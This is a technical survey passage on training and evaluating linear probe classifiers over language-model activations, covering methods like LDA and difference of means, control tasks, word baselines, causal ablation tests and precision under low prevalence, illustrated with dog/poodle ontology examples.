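Logistic regression gives another direction for the original four points. As the penalty approaches zero, its boundary gets closer to the one with the widest gap between the classes, and its weights become proportional to (1, 1).

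| Method | Direction of w | Threshold | Score of (2, 0.5) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 1) | 4 | 4.5 | present |
| LDA, with variances of 4 and 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.75 | 1.5 | absent |
| Logistic regression, almost no penalty | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.5 | present |

The first and last rows differ because of the negative example (0, 1). The difference of means counts every example equally, and without (0, 1) it would be (1.5, 1.5), the same direction as the last row. The lightly penalised logistic regression would give the same direction with or without (0, 1), because the widest gap here depends only on the closest positive and negative, (2, 1) and (1, 0), which differ by (1, 1). If both classes formed bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance, LDA and logistic regression would converge on the same direction as the number of examples grew. If the clouds were also round,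 the difference of means would converge on it too.

The midpoint is a default threshold. It makes sense when misses and false alarms are equally bad and the concept is about as common in use as in training. A researcher who cares more about precision can raise the threshold until precision on the validation set is high enough.

### More dimensions than examples

In a plane, a straight line can separate three points however they are labelled, as long as they aren't in a row. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for d + 1 points, and it can usually separate up to about 2d randomly labelled points. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers per activation, so this limit is roughly 8,000 examples. A linear classifier could therefore reach 100% accuracy on the 100 texts it was trained on, even if their labels were chosen by coin toss.

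At this scale, perfect accuracy on the training set therefore doesn't show that a classifier will work on new texts. Infinitely many boundaries achieve it, and most of them classify new texts poorly. Without a penalty on the weights, logistic regression doesn't converge, because scaling up weights that already classify every training example correctly always lowers the loss.

The L2 penalty makes the solution unique. As the penalty gets stronger, the direction of the weights turns towards the difference of means. A strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, so with balanced classes every output stays near 0.5. The step formula above then moves the weights almost exactly along μ₊ − μ₋. The difference of means is in effect logistic regression with a very strong penalty, which helps explain why it can work with few examples.

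Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) needs many examples because it has to estimate and invert the covariance matrix of the activations. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, this matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions. Researchers can make it invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, or they can first reduce the activations to a few hundred dimensions.

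### A recipe with 5,000 examples per class

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each concept, they collected 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts of up to 60 tokens and set aside 20% of each class for validation. They took the last token's activation at each layer and computed the difference of means. To classify texts, they reduced each activation to 200 numbers with principal component analysis, applied the LDA correction and used the midpoint threshold.

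| Concept | Accuracy on Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90.0% (layer 22) | 90.9% (layer 14) |
| Truthfulness | 88.2% (layer 14) | 55.2% (layer 1) |
| Reasoning | 87.6% (layer 15) | 76.5% (layer 9) |
| Sentiment | 80.1% (layer 21) | 63.0% (layer 15) |

Palit and colleagues reduce each activation to 200 numbers because, they say, Gemma's activations have substantially more dimensions (2,304) than there are training examples. But their own figures give 8,000 training examples (80% of 10,000), which is more than the number of dimensions. The reduction may still help, because it cuts the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix from about 2.7 million to 20,100.

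For the table, the group chose the layer where the average score of the positives rises most steeply, provided that its accuracy was close to the peak. The layers listed are therefore not necessarily the most accurate ones. The group used this rule because they wanted to trace how the model builds up a concept, and later layers can carry forward what an earlier one computed. Validation accuracy is a better criterion for someone who only wants a detector.

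For the tracing, they used the difference of means without the correction, citing evidence that it has a closer causal link to the model's output. Raw scores from this direction are easy to misread because the zero point of a score without a bias is arbitrary. They take the average raw score of −21.44 for reasoning as a sign that the classifier detects the absence of reasoning, but a negative score alone doesn't show this. In the worked example, both negatives have scores above zero, and subtracting 5 from every number in the data would make all four scores negative without changing the classification.

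They also adjusted the four directions to be at right angles to one another. This would be a poor choice for an ontology, where the directions for *animal* and *dog* ought to overlap. Removing the *animal* part from the *dog* direction would leave only what distinguishes dogs from other animals.

### Linear relational concepts

The methods above use the model only as a source of vectors. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) instead derives a concept's direction from how the model computes a relation. Each concept combines a relation (*located in the country of*) with an object (*France*), and the paper uses the concept's direction to classify subjects such as Paris.

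Given the words "Paris is located in the country of", the model uses the activation for "Paris" (s) to produce an activation for "France" (o). The computation is nonlinear, but a linear function can approximate it near a given input, much as a tangent approximates a curve:

o ≈ Ws + b

Each entry in the matrix W measures how much one number in o changes when one number in s changes slightly. Chanin and colleagues averaged W and b over 20 prompts covering a mix of cities and countries. In Llama2-7b, they took s from layer 17, at the last token of the city's name, and o from layer 21, averaged over the tokens of the country's name.

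They then reversed the function to ask which subject activation would lead to "France":

v = average of W†(o − b), scaled to length 1

W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only the 192 strongest of its 4,096 dimensions. The result, v, is the direction for *located in the country of France*. Each city was assigned to the country whose v gave the highest v · s.

They tested the method on factual, linguistic and commonsense relations, and on some that reflect social biases, excluding questions that the model answered incorrectly. On Llama2-7b, the method averaged 81% accuracy across relations. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, reached 73%, and averaging the activations for each object reached 70%.

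The method probably does better because it needs fewer examples of each object. Many objects had only one training example, which is very little data for training an SVM. The matrix W captures how the model maps any city to its country, so prompts about Japan or Peru help to find the direction for France. When the group estimated W from a single prompt, accuracy was 69% if the prompt concerned a different object and 31% if it concerned the same one. They can't fully explain this but suspect that using a different object has a regularising effect. Discarding 95% of the dimensions of W also improved accuracy greatly, probably because it removes noise as a strong penalty does.

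The method's advantage over the SVM is 8 points when each relation counts equally but only 2 to 4 points when each test example does, so the method must help most in relations with few examples. Using the model's final layer and only the first token of the object, as earlier work did, reduced the method's accuracy to 74%, compared with 73% for the SVM. The SVM also had no bias term, so its accuracy may understate what a normal classifier could do. On another model, GPT-J, the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant overall, and the SVM was ahead in two of five random splits.

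For an ontology, the natural relation is "is a kind of", with prompts such as "A poodle is a kind of". But the method assumes that each subject has one correct object, whereas *dog*, *animal* and *organism* are all correct for a poodle. It also picks the best of several answers even when none is correct, so a yes-or-no classifier would need a threshold as well. Finally, it needs a subject word, and a paragraph may describe a barking animal without naming it.

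### Is a flat boundary enough?

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) tested nonlinear classifiers, called recursive feature machines, on hallucinated, harmful, toxic and untruthful text. A recursive feature machine predicts a new activation's label from its similarity to the training examples. It then measures which directions in the activations most affect its predictions, gives those directions more weight in the similarity measure, and repeats the process. A second predictor combines the projections of every layer's activations onto the most influential directions.

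If that second predictor is linear, the whole classifier is linear in the activations, however the directions were found, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Their results therefore allow a comparison between better directions and a curved boundary. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, with linear regression as the linear method:

| Test | Linear, best layer | Linear, all layers | Nonlinear search for directions, linear output | Nonlinear throughout |
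|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (accuracy) | 92.0% | 92.9% | 93.7% | 93.8% |
| HaluEval, general (accuracy) | 78.6% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| FAVA (accuracy) | 62.6% | 66.1% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| AgentHarm (F1) | 0.783 | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.689 |
| ToxicChat (F1) | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.645 | 0.722 |
| TruthGen (F1) | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.870 |

Using all layers instead of one improved the linear classifier on five of the six tests. The curved boundary clearly helped only on ToxicChat. On the two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B, the fully linear version was the best multi-layer classifier on that test. The FAVA figures have standard deviations of about 4 points, so the differences in that row could be noise. None of the concepts comes from an ontology, but the results suggest trying more layers before a curved boundary.

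In a smaller comparison in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear classifiers were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions about which model and which layers encode direction and orientation.

Linear classifiers can fail badly when the information is in only a few of many tokens. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained classifiers to predict the final answers that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave to multiple-choice questions. A linear classifier reached 32% accuracy and an attention classifier 88%. An attention classifier gives each token two linear scores, one for the evidence the token provides and one for how much that evidence should count. The combination is nonlinear because each token's weight depends on the text. An attention classifier trained on random labels reached only 28%, so the extra flexibility alone doesn't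 explain the result. Both types used the same training settings, which may have suited the linear one less well. For a *dog* classifier that has to find one mention in a long document, weighting tokens this way is likely to matter more than a curved boundary.

### Thousands of concepts

The weights of the linear classifiers form a matrix with one row per concept, so a single matrix multiplication gives all the scores. The number of weights is the number of concepts times the length of the activation. HatCat's list has 7,269 concepts and a Llama-3-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, which gives about 30 million weights, or 60 megabytes at two bytes each. Scoring a token takes one multiplication per weight, less than half a percent of the roughly 8 billion multiplications the model itself needs. HatCat's published classifiers use Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 numbers per activation, so the same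 list would need about 19 million weights. Reading several layers multiplies these figures by the number of layers.

Training costs more. At 10,000 texts per concept, as in Palit and colleagues' recipe, the list would need 73 million texts, and storing one activation from a single layer of Llama-3-8B for each would take about 600 gigabytes. A shared pool of texts, with labels carried up and down the hierarchy, would reduce this considerably. LDA is particularly cheap in that case:

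w_c = Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ)

Here μ_c is the mean activation of the texts with concept c, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the whole pool. The formula gives the same direction as fitting LDA to each concept against the rest of the pool, so the researcher needs to invert only one matrix for all 7,269 concepts. But the negatives for *dog* are all the other texts in the pool, with no extra weight on texts about wolves.

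A cascade can also save computation by running the broad classifiers first and going on to a concept's children only if the concept is present. If only one concept were present on each of the five levels of HatCat's list, and each had an average number of children, a cascade would run about 40 classifiers instead of 7,269. This saves very little for linear classifiers, since the full set already takes little computation. A cascade makes more sense for HatCat's nonlinear networks, which have about 320,000 weights each. Running all 7,947 of them would take about 2.5 billion multiplications per token, more than half of what Gemma 3 4B needs to process the text.

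A cascade does have an advantage in training, because each classifier only has to separate a concept from its siblings. The *dog* classifier, for example, can be trained on dogs against wolves and other animals. In the earlier toy case, the classifier trained only against the wolf story also flagged the recipe for hot dogs. In a cascade, the *animal* classifier would have rejected the recipe before it reached the *dog* classifier.

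The disadvantage is that a miss near the top prevents the cascade from detecting any concept below it. If the classifier at each of five levels detects 95% of true cases and the errors are independent, the cascade detects only 77% of the cases at the bottom. The classifiers at the top must also learn the broadest concepts. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) measures this kind of failure in image models as the distance between the final output and the last correct step down the tree.

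A softer version multiplies the probabilities along the path instead of stopping. If the outputs are 0.9 for *animal*, 0.8 for *dog* given an animal and 0.6 for *poodle* given a dog, the probability of *poodle* is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43. A narrow concept can then never get a higher probability than its ancestors, which rules out a dog that isn't an animal. But this method requires running every classifier on the path, and their outputs have to be reliable as probabilities.

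One can also infer broad concepts from narrow ones. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found that image networks trained on 1,000 narrow classes did better than those trained on broader classes, even when tested on the broader labels. But those classifiers pick one class per image. With separate yes-or-no classifiers, a rule that outputs *animal* whenever any kind of animal is detected would accumulate their false alarms. With 1,000 kinds and an independent false alarm rate of 0.1% for each, the rule would wrongly output *animal* for 63% of texts without an animal.

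## Testing what a high accuracy shows

Suppose one of these methods gives a *dog* classifier 95% accuracy on held-out texts. The classifier may have found information about dogs that the model computes and uses. But it could reach the same accuracy by memorising which words go with which label, by picking up words that often appear near mentions of dogs, or because the test texts closely resemble the training texts. The information it reads may also have no effect on the model's output. Each possibility needs a different test. Even a classifier that passes them all can produce mostly false alarms if dogs are much rarer in the texts it is used on than in the test set.

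### Control tasks and selectivity

A held-out test set exposes a classifier that has only memorised its training examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports 591 classifiers that fitted their training data almost perfectly. On the test data, 426 of them ranked the right answer in their top ten less than 10% of the time. But if the same words appear in the training and test sets, the test won't reveal that a classifier has memorised them.

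Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their classifiers read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. If "cat" drew *adverb*, it was an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a classifier can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the selectivity:

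selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Classifier | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear classifier beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear classifier also memorised a good deal, since it got 71% of the random labels right. Dropout, a popular method that randomly blanks out inputs during training, did not reliably make the nonlinear classifiers more selective.

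Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the classifier relies on it there. On an untrained version of the network, which had not learned how words combine, accuracy was still 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6.

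A control task for a *dog* classifier that reads single words could use a random set of nouns as large as the set of words for dogs. *Learning to Read Out* does something similar for 35 WordNet categories, using random sets of tokens matched to each category. It also trains classifiers on only the tokens' frequency, length and similar properties, which would show whether animal words, for example, can be distinguished merely because they are short.

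The review *Probing Classifiers* points out that control tasks are harder to design for whole texts, because most texts occur only once and so have no fixed label to memorise. One solution is to attach the random labels to another property that the classifier could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses classifiers to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers transplant them. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a classifier could do well from position alone. One control therefore gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real classifiers beat the second control by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another. For generated texts about dogs, a control could assign random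 labels by setting, with one label for all the kennel texts and another for all the courtroom texts.

Later work has found several problems with selectivity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best model for the control task simply memorises the labels. They propose comparing the activations with a simplified version of themselves, though *Probing Classifiers* cites later work that found the two approaches almost equivalent. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects the effort of learning a task as well as the final accuracy, and they report that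 it needs less tuning.

High control accuracy can also come from the activations rather than the classifier, because activations contain the identity of the word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reaches 74% accuracy on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggest otherwise. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, selectivity is negative for two properties of sentence structure, because the word is easier to read from the activations than the property. When the training and test sets share no word sequences, memorisation doesn't help and the control score falls below zero, so selectivity is higher than the real score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't apply when every test word is new.

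Reviews such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still present selectivity as the standard check. It works best for comparing classifiers or layers on the same words, and a selectivity of 26 means little by itself.

A simpler check, used by Abdelwahab and colleagues, is to shuffle the labels across examples. Accuracy on new texts should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, the test set has probably leaked into training, or the researcher has chosen the best of many results. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), shuffled labels gave an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers but up to 0.622 at the best layer, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for real labels. However, shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels, so a classifier that only looks for the word "dog" would still pass this check.

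### Baselines that use only the words

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify a token from its activation and found this easy in the earliest layers. A *dog* classifier on an early layer could therefore be detecting little more than particular words. Palit and colleagues found signs of this when they traced their classifiers back to simpler features in the model. Two features in the first layer carry most of the signal for toxicity. One feature behind the sentiment classifier responds to superlatives and other words of praise, even in proper names, where they express no sentiment (a shop name containing "Best" might be an example).

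Researchers can test how well the words alone predict the labels by training a linear classifier on word counts from the same texts, with the same split. This bag-of-words baseline doesn't use the language model. A common version, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that occur in many of the texts. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a collection of fake news, explains that if such a simple method already does nearly perfectly on a test, a high score on that test can't be evidence of anything more sophisticated.

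An input-embedding baseline trains the classifier on the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer. Similar words have similar vectors, so this baseline can generalise from "beagle" to "poodle", which word counts can't do. If a classifier on a later layer does better, the difference comes from what the model computes from context. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses this baseline together with a control task that gives each word a random part of speech. *Learning to Read Out* adds a baseline that uses the same model before any training, which shows how much a classifier can extract from an untrained network.

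Results from such comparisons vary. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a TF-IDF classifier and an activation classifier on the same synthetic texts and tested both on other datasets. The TF-IDF classifier was significantly worse, so the activations contained information that the word counts lacked. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to detect malicious requests. Both kinds had 99% accuracy on texts like those in training but only about 23–30% on cleaned versions of the datasets. The paper concludes that the classifiers had learned superficial patterns. Accuracy was higher on paraphrased texts, at 83% for a linear classifier and 90% for a nonlinear one.

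As with *ambition*, words are legitimate evidence for *dog*, so a baseline that does as well as the activation classifier doesn't show whether the classifier relies only on words. A better test would include texts where the words are misleading, such as recipes for hot dogs and stories about an animal that barks at the postman but is never called a dog.

### Splitting by word, subtype and source

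A random split puts similar examples in the training and test sets. Researchers found this problem years ago in classifiers trained to recognise "is a kind of" pairs. In an example from *HyperLex* (2016), the training set contains (dog, animal), (cow, animal) and (cat, animal). A classifier may learn only that "animal" is a typical broader term, and then accept any pair that ends in "animal", including (brick, animal).

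*Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) prevented this with a lexical split, in which the training, validation and test sets share no words. The validation set needs its own words too, because tuning the settings on words from the training set would reward memorisation. The drawback is that researchers have to discard every pair whose words belong to different sets.

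The effect can be very large. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues on 576 WordNet pairs, with activations from the language model BERT. Accuracy was above 90% when only the broader word was new to the classifier, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. That classifier had to judge pairs of words, which is harder than detecting one concept, so a *dog* classifier may lose less accuracy.

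For *dog*, a researcher could hold out words, subtypes or sources:

| Held out | Example | What a fall in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Hound" and "puppy" occur only in the test set | The classifier relied on particular words |
| Subtypes | All texts about poodles are in the test set | It learned the breeds in the training set rather than dogs in general |
| Sources | Generated sentences for training, news reports for testing | It relied on the style of the generated sentences |

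A split by word should keep "dog", "Dog" and "dogs" in the same set. An ontology makes the split by subtype easy because it lists the descendants of each concept. The negatives should be split too, so if wolves are in the training set, the test set should include another relative of the dog, such as foxes. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out whole types of scenario so that its classifiers can't succeed by recognising a familiar setting.

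A classifier can fail on texts from a new source even when the model has the concept. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied classifiers that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. They partly separated correct from incorrect answers on data like their training data. They did this less well when trained only on other datasets, and largely failed when trained on a different kind of task. A new classifier trained on each dataset could still do well, so the activations still contained the information but represented it differently. A researcher whose *dog* classifier fails on a new source should add texts from more sources to the training set before concluding anything about the model.

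### Readable information and used information

Classifiers detect correlations in activations rather than causes of the model's behaviour, which Sharkey and colleagues count among the field's open problems. For example, in an experiment described in *Probing Classifiers*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which some property had the same value in every example, so the property could not help the models with their task. Classifiers could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

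To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it and check whether the output changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this in two ways, which in slightly simplified form are:

adding the direction: h′ = h + αd

removing the direction: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

Here h is the activation, d is the direction scaled to length 1, α is the size of the push and μ is a reference activation such as the average. Suppose h = (3, 2), μ = (1, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The difference h − μ is (2, 1), and its dot product with d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Removing the direction gives h′ = (3, 2) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 0.4). The new activation matches μ along d, and its component at right angles to d is unchanged.

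Any large enough change to the activations can disrupt a model, so the paper also moves them the same distance along random directions. To test the *dog* direction, for example, one could ask a model which animal is barking in a story. If removing that direction changes the answers no more often than removing a random one, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the *dog* direction.

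*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied this kind of test to a classifier for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, and ranked the features by their importance to the classifier and to the model's answers. The two rankings had little in common. Removing features important to both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the classifier and 1% for random features. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a medical triage case in which a classifier could detect hazards with an AUROC of 98%, but four kinds of intervention failed to use that information.

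It is harder to show that a model doesn't use a concept. The same information may lie along several directions, so removing one doesn't test whether the model needs the concept, as *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) argues. *Probing Classifiers* describes a method by Elazar and colleagues that addresses this by training a classifier, removing its direction, and repeating this on what remains. Even with this method, they found that removing a property that classifiers could read accurately didn't always do much harm to the model's predictions.

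The researcher may also have pushed in the wrong direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that the best weights for reading a concept generally don't point in the direction in which the two classes differ. In the earlier example of linear discriminant analysis, the class averages differed by (2, 1), but the best weights were proportional to (0.5, 1), so adding a multiple of those weights to the average negative would never produce the average positive.

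Whether the model uses the information that a classifier detects matters a great deal when the aim is to explain the model's output, or to claim that the model was reasoning about a dog when it gave an answer. A detector that only has to find texts about dogs can work with information that the model ignores.

### From a balanced test to real use

Most of the tests so far have roughly as many positives as negatives, but few concepts are that common in ordinary text. The effect on precision follows from counting. Let p be the prevalence, T the recall, and F the false positive rate, which is the share of inputs without the concept that the classifier flags. Of N inputs, pN contain the concept, and the classifier detects pTN of them. The other (1 − p)N don't contain it, and the classifier wrongly flags (1 − p)FN of those. Dividing the correct detections by all detections gives the precision,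 and N cancels out:

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

A classifier with T = 0.95 and F = 0.05 has an accuracy of 95% at any prevalence. But on 100,000 texts, its precision varies enormously:

| Prevalence | Texts with a dog | Correct detections | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 4,000 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 0.02 |

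The same formula gives p/(1 − p) × T/F correct detections for each false alarm. Here T/F is 19, so precision reaches one half only when at least one text in 20 contains a dog. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, notes that T/F determines which tool is more precise, so the ranking is the same at any prevalence. The precision itself still changes with prevalence. If 2% of citations are false, only 4% of those that GPT-5.1 flags are false.

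In an ontology, a specific concept such as *poodle* is less prevalent than a general one such as *organism*, so its classifier can have much lower precision even with the same recall and false positive rate. Across HatCat's 7,269 concepts, a false positive rate of 5% would produce around 360 false detections per text.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the formula on a detector that finds economic announcements from movements in the price of stock-market futures. Its average precision was 0.955 on two sets of dates where most or all of the candidates were real announcements. On a third set, where only about 10% were real, its precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that the formula predicted. Recall also differed between sets. It was 90% on one of the first two and, calculated from the published counts, about 66% on the third, so it is best to measure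 recall and the false positive rate on inputs like those the classifier will be used on.

Hard negatives can lower precision further. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision was 0.117 with only ordinary negatives, 0.076 when 27% of the negatives were hard, and 0.039 when all were hard. Training on suitable negatives helps preserve precision. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015), a classifier of word relations quickly lost precision as random word pairs were added to the test, but one trained with random pairs among its negatives lost only a little.

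A classifier with a high AUROC can also have poor recall at the strict thresholds that rare concepts require, because AUROC covers every threshold, including those that flag half of all negatives. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports an activation-based monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that detected only 64% of true cases when its false positive rate was limited to 5%. A stricter threshold can be well worth the lost recall. In a worked example in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), with a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8% to 47%. The paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible prevalences, since the true one is rarely known.

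### What to report for one classifier

A useful report on a concept classifier gives enough figures for a reader to work out how it would do elsewhere. Here is an invented example for *dog*, which assumes that the test labels are correct:

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of negatives | 10,000 random web texts; 2,000 texts about wolves, foxes and cats |
| AUROC | 0.99 against the random texts, 0.96 against the other animals |
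| Recall at a fixed false positive rate | 90% at the threshold that flags 1% of the random texts; the same threshold flags 12% of the texts about other animals |
| Prevalence in use | About 0.5%, plausibly 0.2% to 1% |
| Precision in use | About 31%, plausibly 15% to 48%, if the negatives in use resemble the random texts |
| Bag-of-words baseline | AUROC of 0.97 against the random texts, 0.80 against the other animals |
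| Sampling error | 900 of 1,000 positives detected, so a 95% interval of 88% to 92% for recall |

In this example, the baseline shows that the random texts are an easy test and that most of the evidence for the classifier comes from its results on the other animals. The report should also state whether the researcher split the data by word, subtype or source, which layer they chose, and which data they used to choose it.

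The width of the confidence interval depends mainly on the number of test examples. For a measured accuracy of 95%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 99% with 40 examples, and from about 94% to 96% with 2,000. These figures assume that the examples are independent. Texts that come from the same template are near-copies and add little information, so the researcher should resample whole templates when estimating the interval.

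Estimating the false positive rate takes the most data. At 95% confidence, a classifier that flags none of 20 negatives, the number in each of HatCat's tests, could still have a false positive rate of up to about 14%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 negatives with no false positives.

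## How accuracy changes with the specificity of the concept

To study how accuracy changes with specificity, whether between *organism* and *poodle* or across the thousands of concepts in an ontology, a researcher needs a number for how specific each concept is. The three common measures sometimes give different results.

### Three measures of specificity

The simplest measure is depth, the number of "is a kind of" links between a concept and the top of the hierarchy. Another is the number of descendants, which is large for broad concepts and zero for those at the bottom. The third is information content:

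IC(c) = −log₂ p(c)

Resnik introduced this measure in 1995. Here p(c) is the probability that a random mention in a corpus refers to c or one of its descendants. A mention of a poodle is also a mention of a dog, so moving up the hierarchy can't lower p(c) or raise information content. Information content increases by one bit each time p(c) halves.

In 2004, Seco and colleagues proposed a version of information content that needs no corpus. It counts concepts instead of mentions, so p(c) is the share of concepts in the hierarchy that are c or below it. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of count for the WordNet concepts that label a large image collection.

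Suppose that a corpus mentions the five concepts of the small hierarchy 1,000 times, with the invented counts in the fourth column:

| Concept | Depth | Descendants | Own mentions | Mentions with descendants | IC from the corpus | IC from the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0 | 4 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 1 | 3 | 300 | 950 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| dog | 2 | 2 | 550 | 650 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
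| poodle | 3 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 4.64 | 2.32 |
| beagle | 3 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 4.06 | 2.32 |

For *dog*, p(c) is (550 + 40 + 60)/1,000 = 0.65 in the corpus version and 3/5 in the hierarchy version. Only the corpus version gives *poodle* and *beagle* different values. The measures would differ more if the hierarchy also had *oak* directly under *organism*. *Oak* would be as broad as *animal* by depth, but it would have no descendants and the same hierarchy-based information content as *poodle*.

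Each measure has a weakness in a real ontology. Depth is ambiguous when a concept has two parents, as *dog* does in WordNet. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart) resolves this by keeping whichever parents put a concept furthest from the top. The number of descendants and information content computed from the hierarchy both depend on how finely the ontology's editors divided up a subject. Information content computed from a corpus depends on the choice of text, since *poodle* is more frequent on a poodle breeders' forum than in most other text. It also requires text labeled with word senses, because otherwise the "dog" in "hot dog" would be counted as the animal.

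Information content also gives a measure of how close two concepts are, called Lin similarity:

sim(a, b) = 2 × IC(lowest shared ancestor) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

With the hierarchy version, *poodle* and *beagle* have a similarity of 2 × 0.74/(2.32 + 2.32) = 0.32. *Animal* and *oak* have a similarity of zero, because their only shared ancestor is *organism*. A researcher could use this measure to choose negatives at a known distance from a concept. Sariyildiz and colleagues used it to rank 5,146 image concepts by their closeness to the 1,000 that a network had trained on, then fitted linear classifiers to groups at increasing distances. They removed every concept that was a parent of another in the set, so their benchmark doesn't compare broad concepts with specific ones.

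### Specificity and concreteness

Concreteness is how directly people can perceive a thing with their senses. *Poodle* is specific and concrete, *organism* is broad but still fairly concrete, and *envy* is quite specific but abstract. Specificity and concreteness are easy to confuse because the concepts at the top of WordNet, such as *entity*, are abstract, and concepts tend to get more concrete further down. If a classifier for *entity* did worse than one for *poodle*, the reason could be that *entity* is less specific or that it is less concrete.

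*Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) trains linear classifiers on activations from several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, using human ratings of concreteness as labels. The classifiers separate very abstract from very concrete items with high accuracy, even in early layers. Finer distinctions are harder. They are easiest in the middle of the scale, harder at the concrete end, and hardest at the abstract end. Accuracy peaks in the middle layers.

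These classifiers predict how concrete something is, which is a different task from detecting one abstract concept. The difficulty at the abstract end doesn't imply that an *envy* classifier will do worse than a *poodle* classifier, and Abdelwahab and colleagues' *envy* classifier reached about 95%. But the concreteness results do show that the same property is easy to read when the two classes are far apart on the scale and harder when they are close.

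### Why breadth could help or hurt

Texts about a broad concept such as *organism* vary widely, and a linear classifier has to get the activations for all of them on the same side of one flat boundary. Texts about a narrow concept such as *poodle* are much more alike, so a few of them give a fair idea of where the activations for the rest will lie.

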